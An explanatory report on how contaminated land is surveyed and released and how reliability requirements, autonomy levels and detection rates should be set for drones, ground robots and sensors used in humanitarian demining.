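# Reliability Standards for Autonomous Robots in Humanitarian Demining and Explosive Ordnance Disposal

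## How contaminated land is surveyed, cleared and released

Humanitarian demining means finding and removing explosive ordnance so that civilians can use the land again. Explosive ordnance includes landmines, cluster munitions, unexploded and abandoned munitions, booby traps and improvised explosive devices. People with metal detectors have done most of this work, helped by dogs and armoured machines. Drones, ground vehicles and robots with manipulator arms now do part of it, and software makes some of their decisions. They also take part in explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), which means identifying, rendering safe, removing or destroying such items. A reliability standard for these systems sets how well they must perform, and how to demonstrate that performance, before people walk on ground they have searched.

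Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to the Landmine Monitor 2026, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. That is 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group. At least 65 states and other areas have confirmed or suspected contamination with antipersonnel mines. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Civilians made up 84% of the victims whose status was recorded, and half of the civilian victims of known age were children, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report. The casualty counts include only recorded cases, so the true numbers are probably higher.

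### One field, from first report to handover

Land release is the process that turns land suspected of contamination into land that people may use. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), which supports mine action programmes around the world, describes it in its *Land Release Research Agenda* as an evidence-based process of applying "all reasonable effort". This is a technical term for the agreed minimum of work after which an authority may release land even though some risk remains.

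In a hypothetical case, a farmer tells the authorities that a cow has set off an explosion at the northern end of a ten-hectare wheat field beside a village. A front line crossed the field some years earlier.

The first step is a non-technical survey (called "non-intrusive" in the 2026 edition of the international land release standard), in which a team gathers evidence without entering the ground in question. The team interviews the farmer, the neighbours and any former soldiers it can find, reads military records and studies aerial images. It then classifies the land by the evidence. Direct evidence, such as the explosion under the cow or a mine that somebody has seen, makes an area a confirmed hazardous area. Indirect evidence, such as good soil that nobody ploughs, makes it a suspected hazardous area. An earlier scheme had a third class, the "defined" hazardous area. *Amendments to the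 IMAS Land Release Series* (Gray, 2014) explains that the drafters dropped it partly because surveyors could often identify such an area only in retrospect. If the farmer has ploughed four of the ten hectares for several seasons without incident, and the team finds no evidence of ordnance there, the authority can cancel those four hectares, and nobody will search them.

The other six hectares go to technical survey ("intrusive" in the 2026 edition), in which people, dogs or machines physically investigate the ground. GICHD (2011) described the aim as gaining evidence of whether mines are present or absent, so the team may search only part of the area. In the imagined field, the team opens lanes through the six hectares and finds a row of mines in the north and nothing further south. The authority can then release three and a half hectares as "reduced" land. Clearance teams take the remaining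 two and a half. Clearance means removing or destroying all specified explosive ordnance in a defined area to a defined depth, and it is the only stage in which teams search every square metre.

Bonnet (2018), in slides for the GICHD, matched each activity to its product in the same way: cancelled, reduced and cleared square metres. The farmer gets ten hectares back and will walk on all of them, but only a quarter has had a full search. The decision to release the rest depended on judgements about evidence. The distinction matters a great deal for machines, because if a drone survey wrongly supports cancelling a strip of land, no deminer will search it afterwards and find the mistake, whereas an item that a machine misses during technical survey may still be found during clearance.

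In Bonnet's sequence, accreditation (the authority's formal recognition that an organisation, team or system may do a stated task) comes before the work, the operator is monitored during it, and the finished ground is inspected afterwards. At handover the operator delivers a record of where it searched, how deep it went and what it found, and the authority accepts the land on the basis of that record. In Ukraine the process can begin with a farmer's application. Dmytro Panshyn of the country's economy ministry described the steps at a Geneva meeting in April 2026, summarised in UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026). A state centre verifies that the farmer is eligible, opens a tender on a public procurement platform and follows the project through to quality assurance and a certificate.

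Certified land may still contain ordnance. The Sri Lanka National Mine Action Centre's land release standard, *SLNMAS 04* (2024), sets the aim as "justifiable confidence" that ordnance is absent or that teams have destroyed or removed whatever was there. Croatia recently declared itself mine-free after almost 30 years of clearance, but the declaration covers only known mines. Ordnance that remains in released land, or is found there later, is called residual contamination, and dealing with it is a long-term task for the state.

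### Who does what

The national authority is the government body that sets national mine action standards, accredits operators and accepts released land. Many countries also have a mine action centre, which assigns tasks, keeps the database and sends out inspectors. Operators survey and clear the land. Some are charities, such as MAG, The HALO Trust and Norwegian People's Aid. Others are companies, and in some countries soldiers or the civil emergency service do the same work.

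Donors, most of them governments, pay for much of this work and write conditions into their contracts. At the April meeting, the United States said it had contributed more than $385 million over the past year, by far the largest contribution announced there. Japan reported about $80 million for 2025 and Norway about $57.5 million.

The United Nations Mine Action Service (UNMAS) has the mandate to develop and maintain the international standards, and it runs or supports programmes in several countries at war or recovering from it. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD) manages the drafting and revision of the standards on behalf of UNMAS, publishes research and advises national authorities. It does not clear land or approve machines, and no international body licenses demining robots for use everywhere. An official of the national authority normally decides whether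 a robot may work on a particular site, and most of the evidence for that decision will come from the operator or the manufacturer, both of which want the robot approved.

### What the international standards are, and when they bind

The United Nations issues the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), a series of documents on how to plan, carry out and check mine action. The first set, from March 1997, dealt with mine clearance. A revision in 2000 added survey, training, risk education and stockpile destruction, and gave the series its present name, according to the GICHD's *A Guide to the International Mine Action Standards 2010* (2009). Technical committees draft the standards. A Review Board with members from UN agencies, donors, operators, research institutions and national authorities debates and approves the drafts, and a group of senior UN officials formally endorses them. By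 about 2020 the series had 45 standards and ran to more than a thousand pages, according to Fenix Insight's leaflet *Understanding and Implementing Standards*.

In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement for conformity, "should" the preferred method, and "may" a possible one. The GICHD guide adds that "shall" does not occur very often. A manufacturer's statement that a robot is "IMAS compliant" is hard to interpret because it could mean that the robot meets a handful of mandatory clauses, or that it also follows the much larger body of recommendations. Fenix Insight likewise notes that the meaning of compliance can be difficult to determine. Asking which clauses the robot meets, and for the evidence on each, helps clarify such a claim.

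IMAS have no legal force by themselves, but acquire it mainly through national standards and contracts. Countries write their own standards with IMAS as the framework, and these, according to the GICHD guide, "will not necessarily follow the IMAS in every respect". Sri Lanka's standards, for instance, have separate chapters for non-technical survey, technical survey, manual clearance, mechanical demining and the clearance of former battle areas. Where the United Nations acts as the national authority, it may apply IMAS directly. Donors and operators can also make conformity with IMAS a condition of payment in their contracts. The operator's standing operating procedures, which rank below both national standards and contracts, contain the detailed instructions that a team follows.

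This arrangement lets a country fit the rules to its own mines, soils and institutions, but it also lets national rules diverge. Fenix Insight observed that national standards and operators' procedures often lag behind changes in IMAS. UNMAS's *NTSG Part 1* (2025) lists yearly revisions to South Sudan's rules, the latest in November 2025, but not every country has the staff to update its rules that often. A robot is subject to the edition in force in the country where it will work, together with the contract, and either may predate that kind of machine.

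### Why a military breach is a different task

Armies also remove mines, and several kinds of demining machine were developed from military equipment. In a breach, soldiers open a lane through a minefield so that a force can cross it, often under fire. They may push a plough or a roller ahead of a tank, or fire a rocket that drags a line of explosive across the field and then detonate the line. Speed matters most, because a force that has stopped in front of a minefield is a target. The commander accepts that some mines may remain in the lane and some vehicles may be lost, and weighs those losses against the risks of waiting.

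Breaching opens a lane for vehicles and leaves most of the minefield in place. A plough pushes mines into the banks of soil on either side of the lane, where they can remain live. That is tolerable for a column of armoured vehicles that will pass once and keep to the track, but useless to a farmer who will work the whole field every year, on foot or on an unarmoured tractor, with children nearby. Humanitarian clearance must therefore deal with every specified item across the full area, down to the agreed depth, and can take weeks over ground that a breaching team would cross in minutes. A record of successful breaches shows that a machine survives explosions and gets vehicles through, but gives very little information about how many mines it leaves behind.

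### Two kinds of error

A detection system makes an error when it fails to report a real target (a miss) or reports a target where none exists (a false alarm).

Explosives missed during clearance can harm people years later who had no part in the decision to release the land, such as a farmer who ploughs deeper than before or a family that builds on the plot. Deminers are also at risk when they walk on ground that a machine has wrongly reported as clear. Legal responsibility is often unclear. The GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Mine Action Frameworks* warns that vague rules expose governments and demining organisations to financial risk and leave local communities with few means of redress. It adds that fear of liability can make officials hesitate to release land.

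Each false alarm takes time to investigate, because someone has to mark the spot, approach it as though it held a mine and dig carefully until a nail or a bottle top appears. Most of the ground holds no mines, so this time adds up. Operators worldwide cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 antipersonnel mines, according to figures from the monitoring project Mine Action Review in MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). That is an average of about one mine per 1,400 square metres, or seven per hectare, although real mines lie in rows and clusters. If a detector gave one false alarm per ten square metres and each took ten minutes to investigate (both numbers are invented for illustration), one hectare would produce a thousand false alarms for its seven mines. Investigating them would take about 167 hours, or a month of one deminer's working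 time.

With many detectors, an operator can reduce false alarms by ignoring weaker signals, but some of those signals come from mines. The operator and the donor immediately see more hectares cleared per month, while the people who will live on the land carry the added risk and seldom have a say in how the detector is set. Too much caution can also harm people, because while a team spends a month digging up nails, people in the next village may be walking through a minefield to fetch water. At the April meeting, the World Food Programme asked whether mine action is too slow, too safe or too expensive. No setting protects everybody, so an authority has good reason to decide the acceptable level of risk openly rather than leave it to a supplier's default.

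### Money, and the pressure to automate

Many programmes' budgets are shrinking, even though total spending on mine action rose about 5% in 2025 to $1.1 billion, as Teknisk Ukeblad reports from the Landmine Monitor. MAG notes that international support increasingly goes to a few countries with active wars, while other heavily contaminated countries receive far less. Dependence on a few donors also does damage. In 2025 the United States froze funding across the whole sector, which stalled some programmes, Ruth Bottomley of the Landmine Monitor told UN News (2025). Libya's funding has fallen by about 75% in five years, according to the head of a Libyan clearance organisation who spoke at the April meeting. The HALO Trust's workforce fell from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months.

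Clearance output has also fallen, although the two main sources give different totals. The Landmine Monitor reports that 22 member states of the Mine Ban Treaty cleared 388.3 square kilometres of mined land in 2025, down 18%. Mine Action Review's worldwide total, the 162.88 square kilometres above, is less than half of that and fell by more than 7%. The two evidently count different things as cleared land, so the decline is more reliable than either total. Demand for clearance is rising as people return to mined districts in Syria and armed groups add improvised mines to land that was already dangerous. The treaty also requires its members to clear their mined areas by set deadlines, which many will miss.

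Asked at the April meeting how to speed things up, HALO's chief executive, James Cowan, answered "technology". He argued that a smaller, more skilled workforce could deliver more with new survey tools, better detectors and semi-autonomous machines. This is a reasonable argument, because wages and training take up much of a manual programme's budget, and machines that search ground at a distance keep people away from explosions. But HALO has just lost 4,000 staff, which gives Cowan a strong reason to hope that machines can make up for the loss. The same cuts leave fewer people to search behind a machine, inspect its work or run a trial before it starts. A shortage of money is therefore likely to make an authority more eager to use robots while reducing its ability to check them.

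Some of the people who would have to answer for the results were more cautious. Libya's mine action centre raised concerns about adding artificial intelligence to national standards while remaining accountable to communities. Rabie Al Jawashi, whose Free Fields Foundation first flew survey drones in Libya in 2016, listed questions that remain open ten years later: how to accredit drone survey, how much training its operators need, and whether its results can ever be sufficient on their own.

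## The robots in use and what each decides for itself

Most of the semi-autonomous machines that HALO's chief executive hopes for are still only planned. People steer most of the robots that work in minefields today, and people decide what to do about the objects the robots report. Software does narrower jobs, such as keeping a drone on its flight path, filtering a detector's signals or marking possible mines in photographs.

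Robots called "semi-autonomous" differ in how much they do for themselves. Dropla, a company based in Denmark with engineers in Ukraine, uses the word for its ground vehicles. Jackson explains in *Dropla mine countermeasures* that the only thing these vehicles do on their own is drive between points on a map. InternetUA's *Новий робот дозволяє саперам знешкоджувати вибухівку дистанційно* (2026) uses the same word for Roger, a humanoid robot whose arms a person moves through a virtual-reality headset.

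### Four degrees of autonomy

A scale with four degrees makes such claims easier to compare:

1. Remote operation: a person controls each movement from a distance and interprets whatever the cameras and sensors show.
2. Automated motion: a person sets the route or the task, and software steers, holds height or keeps balance. The software makes no judgement about ordnance.
3. Automated detection with human confirmation: software marks possible ordnance in the sensor data, and a person decides what to do about each mark.
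4. Automated action: the machine digs up, moves or destroys an item, or records ground as clear, on the basis of its own detection and without a person approving that step.

One machine can have different degrees of autonomy for different jobs. A drone may fly a planned route by itself while a human analyst examines every photograph it takes, so it makes sense to rate each function separately.

A robot's competence at one degree of autonomy is weak evidence of its competence at the next. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that in November 2026 a Ukrainian ground robot covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, after troops had scanned the route with a laser and built a 3D map of it. This left the crew free to watch for Russian drones and for mines, which people still had to spot.

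### Cameras on drones

An ordinary colour camera can show a mine on the surface, but nothing under soil or thick plants. In a report on its 2025 innovation conference in Luxembourg, the GICHD judged drone photography effective for small items on the surface where vegetation is low and sparse. The simplest use is remote operation. HALO Trust's *In Ukraine, technology is making demining faster and safer* (2025) describes a team commander who flies a small drone over a suspicious object, photographs it and records its coordinates for the clearance team. Deminers often estimate such positions with binoculars and a compass.

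HALO also trains software to pick out ordnance in large sets of drone photographs, which is automated detection with human confirmation. HALO Trust's *Prince Harry trials cutting-edge mine clearance* (April 2026) says this can cut an assessment from days by hand to hours. By HALO's description, the drone takes the photographs and the models then classify what is in them, although HALO advertises the drone as detecting explosives in real time. Reuters' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (2026) put the models' accuracy at around 70%. "Accuracy" could mean the share of their reports that are correct or the share of real items they find, and only the second would indicate how many mines they miss.

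Drone survey is routine in Ukraine. Mine Action Review's *Ukraine Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) reports that the national authorities attributed the growth in survey and clearance in 2024 to "massive use" of demining machines and scanning drones. Other programmes are at an earlier stage. The Cambodian Mine Action Centre received drones and training from the Chinese company Hopong in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China provides smart drones to boost Cambodia's landmine clearance operations* (2026). The UK government's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* describes the British military's test of a drone system that uses AI to find ordnance for its disposal teams. More trials will follow in 2026 before any decision to buy, according to Army Recognition's *British Army tests AI drone for landmine detection*.

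The Cambodian centre, the Japan International Cooperation Agency and NEC Laboratories Europe have built a model that uses roads, waterways, elevation, population density and past mine records to predict where mines are likely. Before any drone takes off, survey teams would use the model's heat map to choose where to look. The GICHD lists the model as undergoing field validation. Its developers report over 90% agreement with real mine locations, but that figure means little without the size of the area marked as risky, because a model can match more mines by marking more land.

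Thermal cameras can reveal some buried objects because metal and soil warm and cool at different rates. Dropla compares the ground at noon and just after sunset, and flags spots that differ from the surrounding soil by as little as 2 °C as possible mines. The method works for large items such as metal-cased anti-tank mines but not for small ones, and it fails at times of day when the object and the soil are equally warm.

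### Sensors for buried ordnance

A magnetometer measures small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. Iron and steel objects cause them, while plastic and aluminium cause almost none. For a compact object, the distortion shrinks roughly with the cube of the distance. If a mine lies 10 centimetres deep, a sensor held 10 centimetres above the soil is 20 centimetres from it, while a drone flying at one metre is 110 centimetres away, or 5.5 times as far. The signal at the drone is then about 166 (5.5³) times weaker. This helps to explain why researchers told the GICHD that low-flying drones have become better at finding large metal munitions, but that cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines under the soil remain difficult to find.

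A strong magnetic signal can also be misleading. A large object far down and a small one near the surface may give similar peaks, and scrap can hide a mine. According to Jackson, a 50-kilogram piece of metal produces an anomaly three to six metres across, and a mine anywhere inside it could go unnoticed. Ukraine's defence ministry has nevertheless begun to train demining specialists to plan and monitor drone flights with magnetometers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine trains demining specialists to use unique drone-mounted magnetometers*.

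Metal detectors work by electromagnetic induction. A coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives small currents in any nearby metal, and a receiver picks up the field those currents create. The detectors can find aluminium and copper as well as steel. But a plastic mine with a tiny metal part may give no more signal than a nail, and mineral-rich soil, common in Ukraine, also produces signals. With handheld detectors, false alarms can outnumber real items by 80 to one.

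Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the soil and records the echoes from boundaries between materials with different electrical properties. It can detect plastic mines, which account for 80% of missed targets by Dropla's estimate. Stones and roots also return echoes, and water weakens the pulses. Slava Shvaydak, Dropla's chief executive, told Jackson that radar is useless once the moisture in the ground exceeds 70%, and that the best time to use it is a warm, dry month. In Ukraine, drone-mounted radar used by the charity Fondation Suisse de Déminage detected buried targets in dry, uniform soil and surface items under dense vegetation, but it gave many false alarms and needed a geophysics specialist to interpret the results. Handheld detectors that combine radar with induction have cut false alarms to 16 for each real item in some places, but HALO told the conference that the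 ratio remains extremely high in many others.

Magnetic resonance detects the explosive itself, so nails and shrapnel cause no false alarms. The instrument sends radio pulses at a frequency that excites the atomic nuclei of one compound, then records the faint signal they give off. Unlike a metal detector, it cannot find a mine in a metal case, because the metal blocks the pulses. An instrument tuned to the military explosive RDX also does not respond to a mine that contains only TNT.

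The Australian company MRead makes such an instrument, the MineReader. According to the GICHD, HALO deminers tested MRead's technology in a live minefield in Angola in 2024, where it reliably detected plastic-cased RDX mines down to 12 centimetres. *Australian company makes mine detection breakthrough* (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026) reports that the second version detected 50 grams of RDX at depths of up to 13 centimetres under controlled conditions in Brisbane in 2026, including in wet ground and among metal debris. MRead plans operational trials in Angola and Cambodia next, and intends to start manufacturing in 2027. The schedule seems to have slipped, because a notice on ReliefWeb had announced extensive field trials for 2025, and in March 2026 HALO Trust's *As technology transforms warfare, HALO deploys AI, drones and robots* still described further trials as planned. The MineReader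 is handheld, so a person has to carry it to the mine, but MRead hopes to put it on unmanned vehicles later.

No single sensor covers the gaps in all the others, so combining several is an obvious response. The GICHD still calls this only a promising possibility for drones, because researchers lack shared datasets from sites where they know exactly what is buried.

### Ground vehicles that search

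NEO-1 is a Ukrainian wheeled robot that weighs about 60 kilograms and carries a multi-channel metal detector. It searches a lane 1.3 metres wide while an operator watches from up to 500 metres away. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry approved it for use by the armed forces, according to Auto24's *Глаза сапера на передовой*. That approval does not accredit NEO-1 for humanitarian work.

NEO-1 belongs under remote operation because the operator controls the search, but its software makes some choices. It adjusts the detector to the soil and has a mode that screens out small pieces of metal debris. Such a filter could also screen out a mine with very little metal, and the operator would then never receive the signal. The mines that Auto24 names as detectable all have metal bodies, according to its description. The stated search depth of 60 centimetres is also hard to interpret without the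 size of the object at that depth.

Dropla pairs drones with ground vehicles. At its test ground in Ukraine in 2025, several drones surveyed 30 hectares a day, each flying its own planned mission without exchanging positions. Software then combined the readings, ran them through ten neural networks and produced a map of possible mines. Dropla had trained the networks on live munitions buried at the same site, so good results there may not carry over to other ground. Deminers confirm the detections and see the map through augmented-reality goggles, with medium-threat zones in yellow and high-threat zones in red.

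Only the motion of the ground vehicles is automated. One mows vegetation, and the other, the 600-kilogram Mjølner-1, hammers the soil in parallel lanes to set off or destroy antipersonnel mines. Both follow waypoints that the control station sends them.

Jackson reports Dropla's own performance figures and gives no test results to support them. Dropla says its drones narrow a suspected area to the 5% where mines may lie and mark the other 95% safe with 80% confidence. It accepts that 80% is too low to declare land safe, and says the ground vehicles raise certainty to 98%. Shvaydak also claimed 100% certainty for standard mines, but said in the same interview that distinguishing safe land from unsafe with complete reliability would require quantum sensors and computers.

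The goggles show the vehicles' tracks in green, as ground "physically confirmed as safe", but Shvaydak also said that people must check the flailed land by hand afterwards. Until they do, green shows only where the machine has been, and a deminer who assumes the ground is clear might step on a live mine.

### Machines that cut, flail and dig

A flail beats the ground with chains or hammers on a spinning shaft, and a tiller grinds it with a toothed drum. Neither needs to detect a mine, because each treats all the ground in its path. The operator chooses the route, speed and depth.

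Some machines at robotics shows have a driver on board. The operator of the 40-tonne ScanJack 3500, which Ukraine's military showed in June 2026, sits in an armoured cab while the machine works to a depth of 30 to 40 centimetres, according to Euromaidan Press' *40-tonne machine and fleet of robots* (2026). Others are operated remotely. Odessa Journal's *Ukraine demonstrates advanced robotic demining technologies in field trials* lists several, including the GART 5100 and DOK-ING's MV-4 and MV-10, at a 2025 exhibition supported by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2025). Exhibiting a machine shows that it exists and runs, but not that any authority has approved it.

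HALO already uses remote operation. At a site north of Kyiv, an operator in a steel cage wears virtual-reality glasses and steers a large excavator with a joystick from a few metres away. The excavator digs up soil full of unexploded ordnance and feeds it into a grinder. Another operator drives a small loader with a sifting bucket from behind a metal shield. HALO says the loader has raised a deminer's daily output from 1.9 to as much as 200 square metres. HALO's Robocut machines cut vegetation and tripwires ahead of the detectors.

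Sources differ on whether HALO's micro excavators, small diggers that unearth a mine after a detector has given a signal, are automated. The GICHD calls them semi-automated, but HALO Trust's *Harnessing technology* lists remote control and semi-automation for them among HALO's aims for the next five years, and its *Zimbabwe Operational Update* (2025) puts them under manual demining. HALO runs the machines, so its own documents are the better guide, and they indicate that a person operates the digger and that it is not yet automated.

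The diggers are in routine use and excavate up to 86% of the antipersonnel mines at Mavinga in Angola. The GICHD credits the method with excavating 33,000 mines in Zimbabwe and with far fewer accidents per mine. HALO's teams made more than six million excavations by hand in 2024, at 15 to 30 minutes each, and most demining accidents happen during this step. In trials, a micro excavator removed a mine in under a minute. These gains came from a better digging tool and required no software to decide where to dig.

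A Japanese company, IOS, is developing a robot that digs with compressed air. The company began in 2017 with a drill, but this did not reduce the risk of accidental detonation enough. Air moved the soil without pressing on the mine's switch, according to the Government of Japan's *Safer Demining Through Technology* (2025). Results in Ukraine suggested that the system could raise daily productivity by up to 20%. The developers planned larger trials there for 2026 and operational use in Cambodia.

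Military robots have cleared ground much faster. According to *30 km déminés en deux nuits* (Baba Aissa, 2026), ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps cleared 30 kilometres in two nights during an offensive, which would have taken two companies of sappers about a week. The robots were supporting an advance, so the figure doesn't show how quickly robots could clear a farm.

### Robot arms for disposal

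An EOD robot usually has one arm, a gripper and cameras, and its operator controls every movement. HALO's R-BOT, a ground vehicle that its teams in Ukraine use to inspect and remove ordnance, works this way.

Most such robots cannot do tasks that need two hands, so a technician may have to put on a protective suit and walk to the device. Minerva Humanoids, a Californian start-up, built Roger to make that walk unnecessary. The operator moves both of Roger's arms, while software handles balance, navigation and recovery from falls. If the software makes Roger step to keep its balance, that step could disturb a device even though the operator ordered no movement. Roger was still a prototype in October 2026. By then, Minerva had shown its technology at a NATO centre in Slovakia and run field tests at an airport, and it planned its first commercial pilots for that autumn.

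Militaries are testing similar tasks. A British trial in early 2025 included using a robot dog to defuse bombs, identifying threats remotely, opening doors and climbing stairs, according to ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* (2025). In June 2026 a Ukrainian training centre staged a search of a ruined building using only unmanned systems. A drone with AI software built a 3D model and marked the ordnance, and a ground robot with an arm removed it, according to Odessa Journal's *Drones, robots and AI trialed in Ukraine’s humanitarian demining exercise* (2026). "Unmanned" means that nobody entered the building, though people may still have controlled every movement of the arm.

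Teams have traditionally moved a suspicious item from a distance and considered it safe to approach if it didn't explode. Hewitson and Timtchenko (2026) warn in *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* that newer fuzes in some devices react to proximity, magnetic changes or disturbance, and may detonate the device after a programmed delay. A robot can still keep the operator at a distance while it moves such a device, but a successful move no longer shows that the device is harmless. Humanitarian teams have yet to encounter many of these combinations of fuze features, which so far occur mostly where fighting continues.

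### Under water

Robots for dumped or sunken munitions are further from humanitarian use. An autonomous underwater vehicle can follow a programmed course, which is automated motion, and collect sonar or magnetic data. Radar is little use in the sea because salt water absorbs radio waves within a short distance. The GICHD reports progress in such vehicles, underwater sensors and offshore disposal platforms, but describes practical humanitarian responses as limited. In northeast Syria, two charities train local divers to clear ordnance around bridges, reservoirs and canals. Ukraine has no national standards for underwater survey and clearance.

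### Decisions without a person

The table places the main systems by what they do in the field.

| System | Degree of autonomy | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| HALO's image models, Ukraine | Automated detection with human confirmation | In use and still in training, April 2026 |
| Dropla drones | Automated motion; automated detection with human confirmation | Trial, 2025 |
| Dropla ground vehicles | Automated motion | Trial, 2025 |
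| NEO-1 | Remote operation | Approved for military use, June 2026 |
| MRead MineReader | None (handheld) | Trial, October 2026 |
| HALO's large excavator and loader | Remote operation | In use, 2025–2026 |
| HALO's micro excavators | None (a person works the digger) | Routine use, 2025 |
| IOS compressed-air robot | Remote operation | Trial, 2025 |
| HALO's R-BOT | Remote operation | In use, April 2026 |
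| Minerva's Roger | Remote operation of arms; automated motion of body | Prototype, October 2026 |

In humanitarian work today, software steers drones along planned flights, adjusts detectors to the soil, suppresses weak signals and chooses which objects in a photograph to mark. No maker or operator of such systems describes a machine in humanitarian use that digs up or destroys an item based on its own detection, or that releases land. A flail on a programmed route comes closest, since it may set off a mine at a moment nobody chose, but a person has already decided that it should strike all the ground on that route.

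The software also decides which objects to leave unmarked, and human confirmation does not cover those decisions. Suppose that 100 mines are visible in a set of drone photographs, and the software marks 70 of them, which an analyst then checks. To find the other 30, someone would have to look through the unmarked photographs too, which would take up much of the time the software was meant to save. If the survey team then treats the lack of marks as a reason to cancel land, the software has in effect made that decision, even though a person confirmed every mark. An authority can check for this by asking the operator which staff look at the unmarked photographs and what other evidence the team needs before it proposes to cancel the land.

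## Setting the clearance requirement

Finding 70 of 100 visible mines may be good enough to show a survey team where to start, but not to justify cancelling land. Before any trial, an authority should decide which of these jobs the machine is for and how many misses are acceptable. Otherwise, the authority tends to base the standard on the trial result. If a machine finds 94% of the targets after a season of work and a large grant, 94% starts to look acceptable. Under the international standards, an authority has to specify the ordnance, the area and the depth, but how often a machine may fail is mostly left to its judgment.

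### Ordnance, area and depth

Under IMAS 09.10, the international standard on clearance requirements, land counts as cleared when the operator has ensured the removal or destruction of all explosive hazards from a specified area to a specified depth. The standard does not qualify "all" with a percentage. The tasking order for each site sets the area and depth and can add further requirements.

The authority sets a default depth where nobody has reliable information on how deep the ordnance lies. The usual minimum is 13 centimetres below the original surface, which reflects how deep most metal detectors could search when the drafters chose it more than how deep mines lie. A farmer who ploughs to 25 centimetres on land cleared only to this depth will turn over soil that nobody has searched.

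Cambodia's national standard, CMAA's *Clearance Requirements*, dates from 2014 and sets minimum clearance depths of 13 centimetres for antipersonnel mines and 30 for anti-tank mines. It measures both from the original surface to the top of the mine, but a drone or vehicle can only measure from today's surface. A mine buried 10 centimetres deep and later covered by 20 centimetres of flood silt still falls within the 13-centimetre requirement, even though it now lies 30 centimetres down. CMAA warns of this problem in swamps, riverbanks and flood areas, and tells contract writers to state the depth unambiguously. If teams find mines deeper than the contract specifies, the depth must increase after consultation with the authority. A change in the planned land use also triggers a review, so a robot that was suitable when work began may be unsuitable halfway through.

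A minimum depth is also of little use without the size of the object to be found. Technical Note 07.11/03, *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), which the GICHD compiled for UNMAS, advises authorities to set a minimum target size along with the minimum depth. An authority can then ask whether NEO-1's advertised search depth of 60 centimetres applies to objects of that size.

Depth is often the wrong measure in buildings. GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide* explains that a 2018 revision of the definition of clearance allowed "other agreed parameters" besides depth. For a building, these include structural surfaces and loose items, so a robot that searches houses needs a list of what it must examine.

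### The 99.6% standard

The first international demining standards, from 1997, grew out of a July 1996 conference in Denmark that agreed a new universal definition of clearance, according to IMAS's *Land release* (2019), the previous edition of the land release standard. In that period the UN and its agencies adopted a clearance requirement of 99.6%, or one miss in every 250 mines. A percentage is practical because it allows for the misses that every search method makes and gives contractors a target short of perfection. It is unclear why the UN chose 99.6% rather than 99% or 99.9%.

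By 2000 the figure had several critics, and the UN was redrafting its standards. In *Quality Standards for Demining*, Trevelyan (2000), an engineer at the University of Western Australia, saw little intellectual basis for a replacement. Trevelyan wanted to know what quality would be acceptable, how to measure the quality that teams achieved, and how to train and monitor them at a reasonable cost.

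Any percentage requirement for land is very hard to measure, because nobody knows how many mines a field held at the start. After a team has removed 249 mines, nobody can tell whether it has cleared 100%, 99.6% or less. A figure such as 99.6% also makes no sense for a field with ten mines, because missing even one lowers the clearance rate to 90%.

*Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining*, a publication of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, argued that in realistic situations, 99.6% was too low to keep mines from remaining the leading cause of death in a region after clearance.

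The later standards require clearance of "all" hazards and rely on accreditation, monitoring and inspection to provide confidence. They probably changed partly because a percentage is hard to measure in the field. But a trial cannot show that a machine will find all hazards, because a machine that finds every target in the trial may still miss the next one. An authority therefore still needs a percentage as the pass mark for the trial, with a confidence limit that reflects the number of targets used.

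The two requirements are compatible if the percentage applies to the machine and "all" applies to the land. A mine left in released ground is then a clearance failure even if the machine met its specification, and the operator cannot use the permitted miss rate as an excuse.

### Three ways to leave a mine behind

A machine may never pass over a mine. It may pass over the mine without detecting it. Or it may detect the mine, after which a person or a program handles the detection wrongly. The share of mines that the whole system deals with is therefore a product of three factors:

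share dealt with = share of mines on ground covered × share of those detected × share of detections handled correctly

Suppose these are 99.8%, 98% and 99.5%. Then 0.998 × 0.98 × 0.995 = 0.973, so the system leaves 2.7% of the mines behind. In a hectare with 50 mines, about 1.3 will remain on average. If the misses are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one mine remains. A supplier who quotes only the 98% leaves out the other two factors.

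A robot that covers 99.8% of a hectare misses 20 square metres, which could be a gap 20 centimetres wide between two search lanes, running the whole length of a 100-metre field. Mines often lie in rows, and a gap that follows a row will contain far more than 0.2% of the mines. It is therefore safer to specify the widest permitted gap as well as a percentage. The operator should also map the ditches, slopes and tree lines that the machine could not enter. According to *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)*, insecurity can justify postponing work on contaminated land, but difficult terrain does not justify stopping, so somebody else will have to search those places.

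Detection failures cause about three-quarters of the misses in this example, and an average detection rate can be badly misleading. A machine that finds every metal-cased mine and no plastic ones would score 98% in a trial where 2% of the targets were plastic, but it would find nothing in a field of plastic mines. The requirement should therefore set a minimum detection rate for each type of ordnance expected from the survey.

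The third factor covers everything that happens after the sensor responds. A filter may discard the signal as scrap, an analyst may dismiss the mark on a photograph, or a position error may send a deminer to dig half a metre from the mine. An operator can lose the advantage of a good detector through these errors, and a trial that ends when the sensor beeps will not measure them.

A second search with a different tool can help more than a modest improvement to the first. The Norwegian publication argued that no single tool provides the required quality, and recommended using several statistically independent tools in turn on the same ground. If two independent systems each miss 2.7% of mines, together they miss about 0.07%, or 0.04 mines in the hectare that held 50. The second search would roughly double the cost and reduce the number of remaining mines by a factor of 37.

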